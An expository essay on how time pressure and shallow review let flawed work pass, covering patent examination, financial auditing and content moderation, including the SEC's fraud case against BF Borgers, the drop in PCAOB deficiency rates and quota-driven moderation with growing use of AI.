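Polishing, such as improving the formatting, is the most familiar response to a shallow check. A surface feature stays informative for longer if it is hard to produce without doing the work. For example, long descriptions and plentiful tests became much less informative to open-source maintainers when coding agents made them possible with very little effort.

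Submitting more, or longer, material also helps weak work through, because it leaves the reviewer less time for each page. On the detection curve used earlier, a reviewer with 480 minutes finds 80% of defects when 60 reports arrive and 55% when 120 do. A firm that doubles its reports therefore makes everyone's defects more likely to get through. The firm may not intend this and may simply want more approvals, as a worker paid per item may produce more goods of lower quality.

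People can also resubmit rejected work until someone approves it. If each review misses a given defect with probability *m*, and the reviews are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* reviews misses it is 1 − (1 − *m*)^*n*. If reviewers find 90% of defects, an unchanged defective item has a 41% chance of being approved within five attempts. If they find only 30%, it has a 91% chance within two. Reviewers who can see why a colleague rejected the item should do better. Resubmission can also be legitimate, since it lets people correct real faults and gives sound items that were wrongly rejected another chance.

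### Repeat patent applications

US patent applicants can keep trying after a rejection, either by paying for more examination of the same application or by filing a new one based on it. The Hamilton Project's *Decreasing the Patent Office's Incentives to Grant Invalid Patents* (2017), which summarises a proposal by Frakes and Wasserman, argues that the office can therefore never definitively reject an application. A rejected application may come back for more work that the office would have avoided by granting it.

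If every rejected applicant tried again and examiners approved half of the applications each time, each application would need two reviews on average. If examiners approved 80% each time, the average would fall to 1.25, so the office could cut its work by more than a third just by being more lenient.

Frakes and Wasserman looked for signs of this in data from 1986 to 2010. As the backlog grew, the office's grant rate rose in fields where repeat applications are common, such as information and communication technology, relative to fields where they are rare. This comparison helps rule out a general relaxation of standards, which would have affected both groups. It is less conclusive than their work on examiners' hours, because computing changed in many other ways over those years. They also found that the office granted more patents when it was short of money, since much of its income comes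 from fees on granted patents. The backlog was about 550,000 applications when the brief appeared, and Bloomberg Government's *Patent Office Focuses on Backlog as GAO Flags Quality Issues* (2025) put it at more than 830,000.

Applicants pay only part of what each attempt costs the patent office. According to the USPTO's *Setting and Adjusting Patent Fees During Fiscal Year 2025* (2024), a large company paid $1,820 in initial fees for an application, while the office spent an average of $6,165 processing each one. The office covers the rest mainly with the fees it later charges for issuing and renewing patents.

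The same document reports that "continuations", new applications based on earlier ones, rose from about 40,000 in 2010 to 122,800 in 2022, when they made up about 34% of filings. About 80% of continuations are based on an application that itself led to a patent, and their owners are usually seeking further claims on the same invention. The other 25,000 or so a year are more likely to include retries after a rejection, though examiners may still have been considering some of the earlier applications. The figures leave out applicants who paid to continue with the same application.

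Frakes and Wasserman propose limiting each applicant to one repeat. They acknowledge that repeats can be useful in fields such as biotechnology, where applicants refine the scope of a claim over time. The patent office tried to impose a limit in 2007, but critics questioned its legal authority. It has since relied on fees, which the National Law Review lists for 2025 as $1,500 for the first request to continue an examination and $2,860 for each later one. A higher fee discourages weak repeats, but it also discourages inventors with little money whose applications an examiner wrongly rejected.

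### Exploitation, adaptation and selection

Reviewers can see the same pattern, work that looks better without being better, for three different reasons.

In deliberate exploitation, someone knows the work is defective and relies on the reviewer to miss it. Examples include a repair firm that invents an invoice because nobody reads invoices and an auditor who falsifies working papers before an inspection. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a South Carolina teacher who gave pupils the answers to a state test to improve her performance rating.

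In honest adaptation, people adjust to shallow checks without deceiving anyone. A teacher who spends more lessons on the skills in the test may believe that this is what the school wants, and the school may have said so. If the insurance office returns reports with weak summaries but never comments on invoices, a conscientious firm will conclude that summaries matter more. The office has to change its feedback, because the firm has broken no rule and a larger penalty would have no effect.

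Selection happens even if nobody changes how they work. Suppose 1,000 items include 100 with visible defects and 20 with silent ones, and a reviewer finds 90% of the visible defects and 10% of the silent ones. She approves 10 items with visible defects and 18 with silent ones. Silent defects therefore rise from 17% of all defects before the review to 64% after it. The review removes 92 of the 120 defects, but another check like hers would miss most of the 28 that remain.

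Selection can then reinforce itself. If newcomers use approved reports as templates, they copy any hidden faults in them, much as the citizens in Ishikawa and Fontanari's model copied whoever was doing well. Firms whose natural style suits the reviewer win more business and hire more people, while firms with careful figures but clumsy summaries lose business. Training a language model on hurried human ratings can similarly favour errors that look good, without the raters or developers intending it.

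An office can't tell these cases apart from the reports alone, but following the same firms over time can help. If each firm's reports become tidier while its figures get worse, the firms are responding to the review, honestly or otherwise. If no firm changes but the tidy ones submit a growing share of the reports, the cause is selection, and it would be unfair to accuse the tidy firms of gaming the review.

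## Workload and premature sign-off in financial auditing

Financial auditors review a company's accounts, and colleagues and regulators then review the auditors' work. An auditor who runs out of time can miss an error in the accounts and still leave a file that looks as if she had checked for it.

A company's managers prepare its financial statements, and an outside audit firm gives an opinion on whether the statements are free of material misstatement, meaning an error or fraud large enough to matter to someone who relies on them. The opinion provides "reasonable assurance" rather than certainty because auditors examine only part of the evidence.

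### How a signature can replace work

An audit team starts by deciding where a material misstatement is most likely. It then tests the company's controls, which are safeguards such as a rule that a second employee must approve large payments. It also tests the figures themselves. To test revenue, a junior auditor might pick 60 of the year's sales and trace each one to an order, a delivery note and a payment. She records these checks in a "workpaper" and signs it off.

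A senior auditor or manager reviews the workpaper. The engagement partner, who is responsible for the whole audit, usually gets involved towards the end and signs the opinion. For companies listed in the United States, the firm cannot issue the opinion until an engagement quality reviewer has also approved the work.

PwC used 110 auditors and more than 43,000 hours to audit Samsung Electronics in 2014, according to *Auditors’ Responses to Workload Imbalance and the Impact on Audit Quality* by Heo, Kwon and Tan. No partner could repeat that much work, so partners have to trust the signatures of people lower down. For a sample of 60 sales, a junior auditor may be the only person who saw the delivery notes. If she traced only 40 of the sales but signed for all 60, her workpaper would look the same to everyone above her as if she had traced them all. Heo and colleagues cite experimental research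 suggesting that later review can't repair an audit if critical evidence was never recorded in the workpapers.

### The shortcuts that researchers study

Researchers use the term "reduced audit quality practices" for deliberate shortcuts that weaken the evidence behind an audit opinion. One is premature sign-off, in which an auditor signs for a step without completing it or noting the omission. Another is accepting a weak client explanation, such as when a finance director says that sales doubled in December because it was a good month and the auditor writes this down without checking. A third is truncating a sample, which means testing fewer items than the auditor selected.

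The harm from a shortened sample depends on which items the auditor drops. If 5% of a company's sales are fictitious, a random sample of 60 has a 95% chance of including at least one. Cutting the sample to 30 at random lowers the chance to 79%. But an auditor in a hurry is more likely to drop the awkward items, such as sales with no delivery note. If those are the fictitious ones, she will find none, even if she tests the others carefully.

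Some auditors finish the work but record fewer hours than it took. This may not harm the current audit, but it makes the time budget look realistic, so the next team may get the same budget.

Shortcuts don't seem to increase steadily as budgets tighten. *Auditor time budget pressure* (1996), which used data from practising auditors, found that shortcuts became much more frequent as budgets approached a level the auditors considered unattainable. As with the detection curve, the next cut may do much more harm even if an early one did little.

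In *The Effect of Risk Misstatement*, Coram, Ng and Woodliff tested experimentally whether auditors consider the risk of misstatement when they take shortcuts. They assigned groups of auditors to four combinations of time pressure and risk, then measured how likely each auditor was to accept doubtful evidence and to truncate a sample. Under time pressure, auditors were less likely to take a shortcut when the risk was high, but this held for only one of the two shortcuts. Coram and colleagues suggest that auditors may be using shortcuts strategically, to save time where they think it will do the least damage. Food inspectors who were running late seemed to do the same. However, auditors can misjudge the risk, and a fraudulent company will try to look low-risk.

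Giving auditors more time may not prevent every shortcut. Gundry and Liyanarachchi (2007), in *Time budget pressure, auditors' personality type*, gave New Zealand auditors hypothetical cases and found that time pressure was related to premature sign-off but not to accepting weak explanations from clients. This might be because questioning a client can be unpleasant as well as slow. The auditor's personality type was related to both shortcuts.

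### What auditors report about themselves

*Auditors' self-assessment of engagement quality and the role of stakeholder priority* surveyed auditors in Sweden at one of the four largest audit firms, known as the Big Four (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC). The questionnaire went to 776 auditors in 217 teams, and 335 replied. The main analysis used 251 of them, from 101 teams with at least two respondents each. Respondents rated the overall quality of a particular audit and reported how far team members had engaged in eight practices that threaten quality.

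Auditors who reported more of these practices rated the audit lower. The link was strongest for signing off unfinished steps and for cutting work below a reasonable level. It was weak for relying too much on the client's own work, although auditing standards restrict this. Partners who put their employer or the client first tended to rate the audit higher than would be expected from the reported practices.

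Most auditors who received the questionnaire did not answer it, and those who had taken the most shortcuts had a reason not to. Asking about "team members" may have made it easier to be frank, but a partner can't report a false sign-off she never noticed. The same person supplied both the rating and the list of practices, so an auditor unhappy with a job could have marked it down on both. The survey is better evidence that auditors regard premature sign-off as harmful than of how often it happens.

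### Long weeks in the busy season

Many companies end their financial year in December, so much of the audit work falls between January and March. Persellin, Schmidt and colleagues (2018), in *Auditor Perceptions of Audit Workloads, Audit Quality, and Job Satisfaction*, surveyed over 700 current and former auditors about this busy season. Respondents reported working about 65 hours a week on average, and often 80 at the peak. On average, they thought quality began to decline beyond 60 hours.

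Of those who described how workload affects quality, 87% said the effect was negative. They mentioned shortcuts, less sceptical judgement and the loss of experienced staff, and most blamed deadlines and staff shortages for the long hours. One senior auditor recalled managers and partners who, late in the season, would "sign off on just about anything". The auditor thought quality had fallen less than people's exhaustion would suggest, because many still felt an obligation to the public.

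The 60-hour threshold is an average of respondents' opinions, and nobody checked their audits. Only 12 respondents were partners, so the survey mostly reflects the views of auditors below that level. Persellin and colleagues also cite an experiment in which auditors under heavy workloads still tended to choose face-to-face review over electronic review when the risk of misstatement was high. Like the results of Coram and colleagues, this suggests that busy auditors still take care over work they consider risky.

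Partners and quality reviewers can be overloaded too. In 2023, the US audit regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), disciplined the firm Marcum. One of its partners had overseen 75 listed clients, and one quality reviewer had been responsible for 118, according to Bloomberg Law's *BF Borgers Collapse Reveals Uncomfortable Truth About Accounting*. If the reviewer had spent a 2,000-hour working year on nothing else, each client would have received about 17 hours.

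Heo and colleagues provide evidence based on audit firms' disclosures rather than auditors' opinions. South Korean law requires firms to disclose when they did their fieldwork and how many hours each rank worked. The researchers studied 1,016 audits from the 2014 financial year. They counted a date as busy if a firm was doing fieldwork for more than 20% of its clients at once, and an audit as a busy-season audit if at least 70% of its fieldwork fell within the busy period.

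Companies audited in the busy season had more misstatements and larger discretionary accruals, which are accounting entries that rest on management's estimates and that a statistical model can't explain from the company's business. These audits took fewer hours overall. Partners and juniors worked about as many hours as on other audits, but senior auditors and audit managers worked fewer. Reducing their hours is a poor way to save time because they supervise the fieldwork and review the juniors' papers.

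Quality suffered less in busy-season audits when seniors and juniors did a larger share of the work, but not when partners did. It also suffered less when the audit firm had done more of its testing before year-end. Firms know when the busy season will come, yet they did not do more early testing for the audits that fell within it.

The companies were not randomly assigned to the busy season, and those audited then may have had weaker accounts for other reasons. The misstatement count also includes only errors that somebody later found. Still, the missing senior hours could plausibly explain the decline, and the figures for those hours come from disclosed records, not from what auditors remember or admit.

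### BF Borgers

In May 2024, the US Securities and Exchange Commission charged the audit firm BF Borgers and its owner, Benjamin Borgers, with fraud affecting more than 1,500 company filings. According to the SEC (2024), 369 clients used the firm's audits and reviews in their filings between January 2021 and June 2023, and at least 75% of those filings included work that did not comply with the PCAOB's standards.

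Borgers had staff copy workpapers from earlier audits of the same clients, change the dates and present them as new. The papers regularly recorded planning meetings that never took place. They also stated falsely that Borgers and a quality reviewer had reviewed and approved the work. The firm agreed to pay $12 million and Borgers $2 million, and both accepted permanent bans from practising before the SEC, without admitting or denying its findings.

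Someone who read only one of these files would have found a recorded meeting, descriptions of tests and the required approvals. The papers might have looked convincing because they came from an earlier file, and nothing in them could show that a meeting had not happened. Investors saw only the published audit report, which stated that the firm had followed the standards.

A reviewer who compared two years' files could have noticed that little except the dates had changed. Debevoise's *SEC Charges Now Suspended Audit Firm BF Borgers* (2024) reports that one staff member entered sign-offs in the names of the partner, the quality reviewer and a staff auditor within seconds of each other. A reviewer could have caught this by checking the times in the electronic log, without knowing any accounting. Asking the supposed participants about a planning meeting might also have exposed the fraud.

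Borgers committed fraud by having his staff fabricate the record, and a lighter workload would not have changed that. In terms of the inspection game, the firm saved most of the cost of each audit it faked, so only a good chance of a heavy penalty could have deterred it.

Large firms also face doubts about their audit records. In November 2026, Australia's corporate regulator reported on 558 audit complaints made inside the country's Big Four firms. It found that 35 raised questions about the conduct of an audit or the misuse of client information, according to The Straits Times' *Australian regulator finds more suspected audit misconduct at Big Four firms* (2026). The most common concerns were falsified work, inaccurate documentation and work recorded without adequate evidence. These are suspicions, and complaints don't measure how common such conduct is. But the regulator also found that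 the firms had treated some complaints as workplace matters instead of questions about audit quality, so their own reviewers may not have looked at the audits concerned.

### Inspecting the auditors

The PCAOB also reviews audits from outside the firm. It inspects the largest firms every year and smaller ones at least every three years, and publishes the results. Its most closely watched figure is the "Part I.A deficiency rate", the share of inspected audits in which the firm signed its opinion without enough evidence to support it.

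The PCAOB's *2025 Inspection Deloitte & Touche LLP* (2026) covers 64 audits, mostly of accounts for 2024. Inspectors chose 48 because of their risk and 12 at random, and a team that studies particular topics chose the other four. Three of the 64 were deficient. In one, Deloitte tested too small a sample of a business unit's revenue and tested no controls over the prices that some units used to record revenue.

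Inspectors face some of the same limits as a partner. They read only part of each audit and rely on the papers the auditor kept and what the company has published. They have no direct access to the company's managers or its books. A deficiency therefore means the evidence was too weak, but the accounts may still be correct. A clean result can't rule out convincingly falsified papers.

The deficiency rate also doesn't measure the share of a firm's audits that are deficient, because inspectors favor audits that are more likely to have problems. The audits they pick at random give a better estimate, but there are few of them. None of the 24 audits that inspectors picked at random at Deloitte in 2024 and 2025 had a Part I.A deficiency. If 12% of the firm's audits had deficiencies that inspectors would find, a random sample of 24 would still include none of them about one time in 20.

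### The fall from 26% to 8%

The Big Four's combined deficiency rate fell from 26% in the 2023 inspections to 20% in 2024 and 8% in 2025. *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (Ho and Flook, 2026) gives the rates for each firm.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
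| Big Four combined | 26% | 20% | 8% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |

In *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, September 2026), George Kramer, who spent 12 years as a lawyer at the PCAOB, doubts that better audits explain the latest drop. He calculates that the 2025 rate would have been between 14% and 17% if the earlier trend had continued. Progress sped up as the rate approached zero, when one would expect it to slow. Kramer puts the odds that the Big Four's improvement was due to chance at one in 14,000.

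Kramer suspects political pressure. Since President Trump returned to office, the SEC has replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members and cut its budget and staff. Firms see a draft report before publication and can ask the board to change it. In 2025, all four final reports had the same date, but in 2026, Deloitte's and KPMG's were dated 21 May, PwC's 12 June and EY's 22 July. Kramer thinks the most likely explanation is that firms challenged findings and the board removed some. This process is secret by law, and he acknowledges that his account is speculative.

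The odds rule out luck, but they don't show whether the cause was a lenient regulator, better audits or a change in which audits the inspectors chose. The PCAOB warns that its results are not necessarily comparable over time, because it looks at a different mix of audits and topics each year.

The timing counts against part of Kramer's theory. The PCAOB's new chair took office only in February 2026. In September 2025, its acting chair, George Botic, had already said that preliminary results for the six largest firms showed a decrease in deficiency rates, according to Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year* (2025). Bloomberg Law's *EY Touts Audit Turnaround in Pending Inspection Results* (2025) reported that on 1 October 2025 EY was forecasting a rate below 10%, which means at most six of its 64 audits. The published report has three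 deficient audits, down from 18 the year before. Unless EY was already counting on successful challenges when it made that forecast, later intervention can explain only a small part of its improvement.

Inspectors could also have become more lenient while still doing the inspections. They still found deficiencies elsewhere, including in about a third of the audits they inspected at BDO and Grant Thornton. Bloomberg Government's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026) reports that they also faulted 66% of the brokerage audits they inspected in 2025, down from more than 75% in 2024. This makes general leniency less likely, but Kramer suspects that the regulator favoured the biggest firms.

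Audit firms have argued privately that the deficiency rate rose after the pandemic partly because inspectors began to cite minor errors, according to a news report carried by CAalley. Deloitte's rate was 5% in 2025, close to its 4% in 2020. If inspectors were stricter in between, some of the recent improvement may be due to their return to the earlier standard.

EY credits its result to a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. The Center for Audit Quality, which speaks for firms that audit public companies, gave the profession's general reply. Its *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026) describes the lower rates as meaningful progress, but also says that inspection results may not be comparable from year to year. That caution weakens the Center's claim of progress as much as it weakens Kramer's suspicion.

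Kramer also found it odd that the PCAOB had published no study explaining the improvement. A staff report followed in October 2026 and, according to *Audit Deficiency Rates Getting Better, PCAOB Says* (Bramwell, 2026), described continued improvement across a broad range of firms. Comparing the draft inspection reports with the final ones would be a better test. Kramer notes that the firms may disclose the drafts to their clients' audit committees, the directors who oversee the audit, and he urges the committees to ask for them.

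### If most accounts are correct anyway

The Center for Audit Quality adds that only one of the 312 audits inspected at the six largest firms in 2025 led to a restatement, a correction of accounts the company had already published. This is less reassuring than it sounds, because inspectors who can't see the company's books often can't tell whether its accounts are wrong.

In *The State of Audit Quality*, Doxey, Mathews and colleagues argue that the best measure of audit quality is how often audited accounts turn out to be materially wrong. Among US listed companies, the rate of material restatements has been below 5%, a common rule of thumb for acceptable risk, since 2007, and has been falling. They estimate that the market value lost when companies disclose such restatements is about 0.025% of the market's average value in a year.

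Doxey and colleagues also consider an auditor who approves everything without doing any work. This auditor is usually right, like a forecaster who always predicts "no tornado". They reply that the auditor would miss any misstatement that did occur, and that accuracy over many audits would reveal the problem.

Restatement rates are an unreliable measure of audit quality because some misstatements never come to light. Suppose 10% of companies' draft accounts are materially wrong, audits correct 60% of these, and somebody later discovers half of the rest. Then 4% of published accounts are wrong and 2% of companies restate. Now suppose auditors do less and correct only 40% of the errors, and only 30% of the rest come to light because the next year's audit is shallower too. Then the share of published accounts that are wrong rises to 6%, but the share of companies that restate falls to 1.8%.

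There is no direct evidence that this has happened, and investors, journalists and whistleblowers can expose errors that auditors miss. The low restatement rate is still good evidence that a 26% deficiency rate did not mean 26% of accounts were wrong. It is much weaker evidence of whether auditors would catch the next large fraud, because honest companies produce correct accounts even when nobody checks them closely.

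The PCAOB plans to spend less of its inspection effort on individual audit files and more on firms' quality-control systems. Vien's *PCAOB approves modernized inspections* reports that the SEC approved changes to the rule behind this plan in November 2026. Inspecting a firm's systems could reveal a quality reviewer with 118 clients, which a single file wouldn't show. But a firm can document a quality-control system that it doesn't follow, and inspectors would have to open some of its audit files to find out.

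## Seconds per decision in content moderation

Content moderators decide whether posts, comments, images and videos break a platform's rules. A moderator may have less than 20 seconds for a post, whereas PwC's audit of Samsung took more than 43,000 hours.

### How a post reaches a moderator

Suppose a woman writes on Facebook that a stranger shouted an ethnic slur at her on a bus, and she quotes the slur. An automated filter first estimates how likely the post is to break the rules, and it can remove a post without human review if the estimate is high enough. Here the estimate is too low for that, so the post stays up, and another user later reports it.

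*QUEST* (Makhijani, Shah and colleagues, 2021) describes how Facebook's review system handled such reports. Each one created a "job", which joined a queue of others in the same language or about the same kind of violation. Software put the most important jobs first, taking into account how serious the violation might be and how many people were likely to see the post.

Software filters and ranks posts without human involvement. When the post reaches the front of the queue, a moderator opens it and can leave it up, pass it to another reviewer or take action, such as removing it. Quality reviewers re-check only a sample of decisions, so they probably won't check this one. If the moderator removes the post, its author can appeal, and another reviewer may then look at it.

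Small changes in workload can greatly change how long posts wait. In one of Facebook's simulations, moving a queue to a Texas office raised the work there by 3%, from 1,601 hours to 1,653, out of 1,660 available. The average time to a decision rose sevenfold, from 189 seconds to 1,343. Having moderators decide about 3% faster would have undone the delay, which makes the time per decision, which the industry calls handling time, a tempting target for managers.

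### Quotas and the quickest decision

Moderators in India routinely received about 1,500 items per eight-hour shift, which left them 15 to 20 seconds for each, according to the University of Queensland's *Judgement call* (2025). The figure comes from *To let content be or not be* (2025), a study in which Chatterjee, Gupta and Thomas interviewed 16 moderators and watched some of them work over a shared screen. Separate fieldwork in India, described in the Weizenbaum Institute's *Within and Without*, also found that moderators made each decision within a few seconds in order to meet targets for quantity and quality. *Beyond Content Exposure* (Abdelkadir, Yang and colleagues, 2026) cites accounts from African moderators who could not skip a post, however graphic, and sometimes worked at double speed.

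The moderators in the Indian study often chose whichever decision took the least time. On one platform, making a post less visible ("de-ranking") took four steps, while removing it took two. If each step took three seconds, de-ranking would use 12 of a moderator's 19 seconds. One moderator said she would never recommend de-ranking and skipped the posts that called for it, so impersonations stayed up until a colleague dealt with them. On some platforms, the same shortcut could cause false alarms rather than misses, because moderators were more likely to remove such posts altogether.

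*Hard labour conditions of online moderators directly affect how well the internet is policed* (2025) reports that moderators also had to be at least 95% accurate. A moderator can meet this target while getting many of the hard cases wrong, so it does not necessarily prevent careless decisions.

Suppose 1,200 of her 1,500 posts are clear and take 12 seconds each, while the other 300 depend on context and take a minute each. Reviewing them all properly would take nine hours, an hour more than her shift. If she gives every post 12 seconds, she finishes in five hours. If she gets all the clear posts right and three quarters of the others, she makes 75 errors, all in the posts that most needed a person's judgement, and still scores exactly 95%.

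The score also counts a miss and a false alarm equally. But *Metrics for Content Moderation*, from the trade association TSPA, points out that several wrongful removals can be preferable to one miss when someone may be in imminent physical danger.

Software made the quick decision even easier by highlighting suspicious words. One moderator, whose supervisor had said to make sure that no highlighted words remained on a profile, removed them without considering the context while the researchers watched. The woman's post about the bus would probably not survive this. Over time, moderators also reduced long guidelines to a short list of obvious violations they could remember. Sixteen interviews can't show how common these habits are, but the researchers also saw some of them directly.

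### Which posts take longer to judge

A quota that allows the same time for every post does harm mainly when some posts are harder than others. In *AI Reasoning Effort Mirrors Human Decision Time on Content Moderation Tasks*, Davidson (2025) tested how much decision times vary by showing 1,854 US adults pairs of invented social media posts and asking which was more likely to break a policy resembling Twitter's. The posts varied in whether they contained a slur, their topic, the author's identity and other features.

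Across almost 30,000 pairs of posts, the median choice took 11.2 seconds. People took 4.5 seconds longer on average when both posts used the same slur or neither used one. They were quickest when one post contained a racist or homophobic term and the other was innocuous. A slur is a surface feature that lets people decide quickly when only one post has it; otherwise they have to consider what the posts mean and whom they target. A quoted slur may be more of a problem for a hurried moderator than these slower cases, because the moderator can reach an answer at once and see no reason to take more time.

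Davidson gave the same pairs to three AI models from 2025 that write out intermediate reasoning before they answer. The models wrote much more when both posts used the same slur or neither used one. People also tended to take longer on the pairs where a model wrote more, by about one second for each standard deviation of extra text. He suggests that a platform could use the length of a model's reasoning to pick out posts for human review. That would be better than giving every post the same time, but the sorting would probably be rough, since one second is a small difference against a mean of 15 seconds.

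The participants were not moderators and had no quota to meet. The experiment also had no correct answers to score their decisions against, so it can show which cases take people longer but not how many errors extra time would prevent.

### Hate speech that stayed on Twitter

Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026), in *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, measured how much hate speech Twitter (now X) left up. They sampled 540,000 tweets from all the public tweets posted on one day in September 2022, covering eight languages and four countries. Three trained native speakers judged each tweet against Twitter's own policy. About 0.29% of tweets were hateful.

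Five months later, 80% of the hateful tweets were still online. Users deleted some of the other 20% themselves, but the data don't distinguish those tweets from ones Twitter removed. Only 8.6% had disappeared because Twitter suspended the account. Hateful tweets were at most 2.8 percentage points more likely to disappear than comparable tweets that weren't hateful. The difference was 29 points for scams and 17 for adult content. Violent hate speech was no more likely to disappear than the rest, though there were too few violent tweets to detect a small difference.

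The annotators agreed less about scams than about hate speech, so scams were not easier to recognise from the text. Twitter may have caught them by other signs. Suspended accounts tended to be new and have few followers, which software can check without interpreting the tweets.

Twitter changed owners during the five months, but Tonneau and colleagues attribute most of the result to the earlier moderation team, which stayed in place for about the first month. The data can't show whether a moderator approved a given tweet or nobody looked at it, though for most tweets it seems more likely that nobody looked. In a simulation with the number of moderators that the company later reported, between 1% and 25% of hateful tweets reached a moderator, depending on the language.

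### What more reviewers would cost

The simulation ranks tweets by a model's estimate of how hateful they are and by how many people have engaged with them, and moderators review the highest-ranked first. With the reported staffing, this would have prevented about a quarter of users' exposure to hate speech. Preventing 80% across the eight languages would have required 21,665 moderators on duty each day and cost 7.9% of Twitter's annual revenue.

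That estimate assumes that each moderator reviews 100 tweets an hour and that three moderators independently review each tweet. Tonneau and colleagues took the speed from Paul Barrett's 2020 report for NYU Stern, in which moderators handled 600 to 800 items a day, and chose the upper end of that range because tweets are short. The cost rises in proportion to the number of moderators per tweet and falls as moderators work faster, so it varies sixfold across the scenarios the researchers tested.

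| Reviewers per tweet | Tweets per reviewer-hour | Total review time per tweet | Moderators needed | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100 | 108 seconds | 21,665 | 7.9% |
| 3 | 200 | 54 seconds | 10,832 | 4.0% |
| 1 | 100 | 36 seconds | 7,222 | 2.6% |
| 1 | 200 | 18 seconds | 3,611 | 1.3% |

In the cheapest scenario, one reviewer spends 18 seconds on each tweet, about as long as the moderators in India had. The simulation assumes that reviewers catch every hateful tweet they see, so 18 seconds is just as effective as 108 in the table. If reviewers caught only 80%, the plan to prevent 80% of exposure would prevent 64%. To get back to 80%, they would have to see every hateful tweet that anyone engaged with. The simulation also leaves out harmless tweets that hurried reviewers would remove by mistake.

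All the alternative scenarios assume faster review or fewer reviewers, and none assumes slower review. At 50 tweets an hour with three reviewers, the cost for all eight languages would double to 15.8% of revenue, more than the maximum fine of 10% of global turnover under the UK's Online Safety Act. For English tweets alone, it would be only about 2.6%. Tonneau and colleagues conclude that hate speech persists because of how platforms allocate resources, and that platforms could afford to reduce it substantially. Their figures support this well for English, where the cost could rise several times over and stay below the maximum fine, but less well for all eight languages together.

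The cost also depends on the aim. Two thirds of hateful tweets got no engagement in their first ten minutes, while the most popular 11% got 80% of the engagement. Getting 80% of all hateful tweets in front of a reviewer, regardless of engagement, would cost 16.6% of revenue at the original speed.

### When the auditor uses the same shortcut

Platforms usually measure a moderator's accuracy by having someone else review a sample of her decisions. This works badly if both of them use the same quick rule.

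Suppose 100 of 1,000 queued posts break the rules, and both the moderator and the auditor remove any post that contains a flagged word. The word appears in 60 of the violating posts and 90 of the harmless ones. The moderator therefore misses 40 violations and wrongly removes 90 posts, which makes her 87% accurate, but the auditor scores her at 100% because they both apply the same test.

A colleague who reads each post in context and gets all 1,000 right would disagree with this auditor 130 times, score 87%, and miss the 95% target. Statistics that correct for chance agreement would not help, because the two people who use the rule agree as a result of sharing it. If the careful moderator challenges his score, he loses more time. The NYU Stern report found that disputes with quality reviewers took up moderators' time and attention.

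Disagreement between a moderator and an auditor is also hard to interpret, because careful people judge some posts differently. Tonneau's annotators had training and detailed guidelines, yet their agreement was only 0.50 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. An audit is a better measure of quality when the auditor has more time than the moderator or can see the conversation around the post.

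Appeals partly check moderators' decisions, because the author of a post knows its context. But as TSPA notes, a low rate of successful appeals can mean that decisions are mostly correct or that users have given up appealing. Authors also have no reason to appeal when a moderator wrongly leaves their post up, although some platforms let the person who reported it appeal.

The best way to measure what moderators miss is to carefully review randomly chosen posts, but this takes a lot of labeling when violations are rare. Tonneau and colleagues had to label 240,000 randomly chosen tweets, three times each, to find 706 hateful ones. Counting removals is much easier but can't show what moderators missed. Facebook reported acting on 22.1 million pieces of hate speech in the third quarter of 2020, but leaked documents cited by Tonneau and colleagues suggest that it removed only about 5% of hateful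 content in 2021.

### Whether filtering leaves more time for hard cases

Platforms argue that automated systems can handle routine decisions, leaving people to concentrate on difficult ones. Meta (2026) announced in March that it would use more advanced AI to enforce its rules over the next few years. It plans to rely less on outside contractors and to use AI for work such as repetitive reviews of graphic content, according to Social Media Today's *Meta replaces moderation staff with AI, expands access to AI support bot*. Mediafax's *Cine va decide ce este permis pe Facebook și Instagram* reports that people will still make the most consequential decisions, including those on appeals against disabled accounts and reports to the police.

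There is good evidence that software can direct moderators to the right posts. In the Twitter data, half of the hateful tweets were among the 3.2% that the best available models scored highest. A moderator who reviewed only those tweets would find hate speech about 16 times as often as one who picked tweets at random. But only about one in 22 of the tweets she reviewed would be hateful, so the low-prevalence effect could still make her miss some.

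The same models did badly when they had to decide alone. They confused hate speech with ordinary insults and with posts that quoted hate speech to discuss it. OpenAI's GPT-5.1, a model from 2025, found most of the hateful tweets only by flagging many harmless ones. It had no special training for the task, so newer systems adapted to a platform's own rules may do much better.

In 2025 Meta moved about half of its human review requests to large language models, and it plans to exceed 90% for some kinds of content by the end of 2026, according to The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*. In Meta's tests, the models made 13% fewer mistakes than people and found 10% more violations. If people made mistakes in 10% of cases, the models would make them in 8.7%. That is a real gain, but people who have only seconds per post are easy to beat. The models also learned from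 past human decisions, so an auditor who shares the habits behind those decisions may count inherited errors as correct.

Employees describe more errors with posts that depend on nuance, particularly in languages other than English. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*, reports that they told *The Guardian* that some teams had lost half their staff and that users found it harder to get mistakes corrected. Both accounts could be true if the models are better on average but worse on hard cases, since insiders notice failures more readily than routine successes.

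Filtering also makes the remaining work harder. HIIG's *Inside content moderation* (2025) notes that the cases left for people are often the most complex and distressing. In the earlier example, 300 of a moderator's 1,500 posts depend on context, and she has time to examine 225 of them if she judges all her other posts quickly. If a filter removes so many clear posts that half of her 1,500 depend on context, she can still examine only 225 of those 750. Her quota would have to fall to 800 for her to examine all the difficult posts properly.

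A platform could lower the quota, since fewer posts need human review. But if it moves half of the posts to AI and dismisses half of its moderators, each remaining moderator has as many posts as before, and the posts are harder. TikTok has also been cutting moderation staff, including about 300 jobs in Ireland. It says automated systems identified and deleted 97% of the material it removed between January and April 2026, according to Capital's *TikTok a anunțat concedieri masive în echipele de moderare*. That figure doesn't show whether moderators have more or less time for each hard case. To show this, platforms would have to publish how long moderators now spend on these cases and how often a slower review reaches the same decision.

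## Training AI models on the judgements of hurried raters

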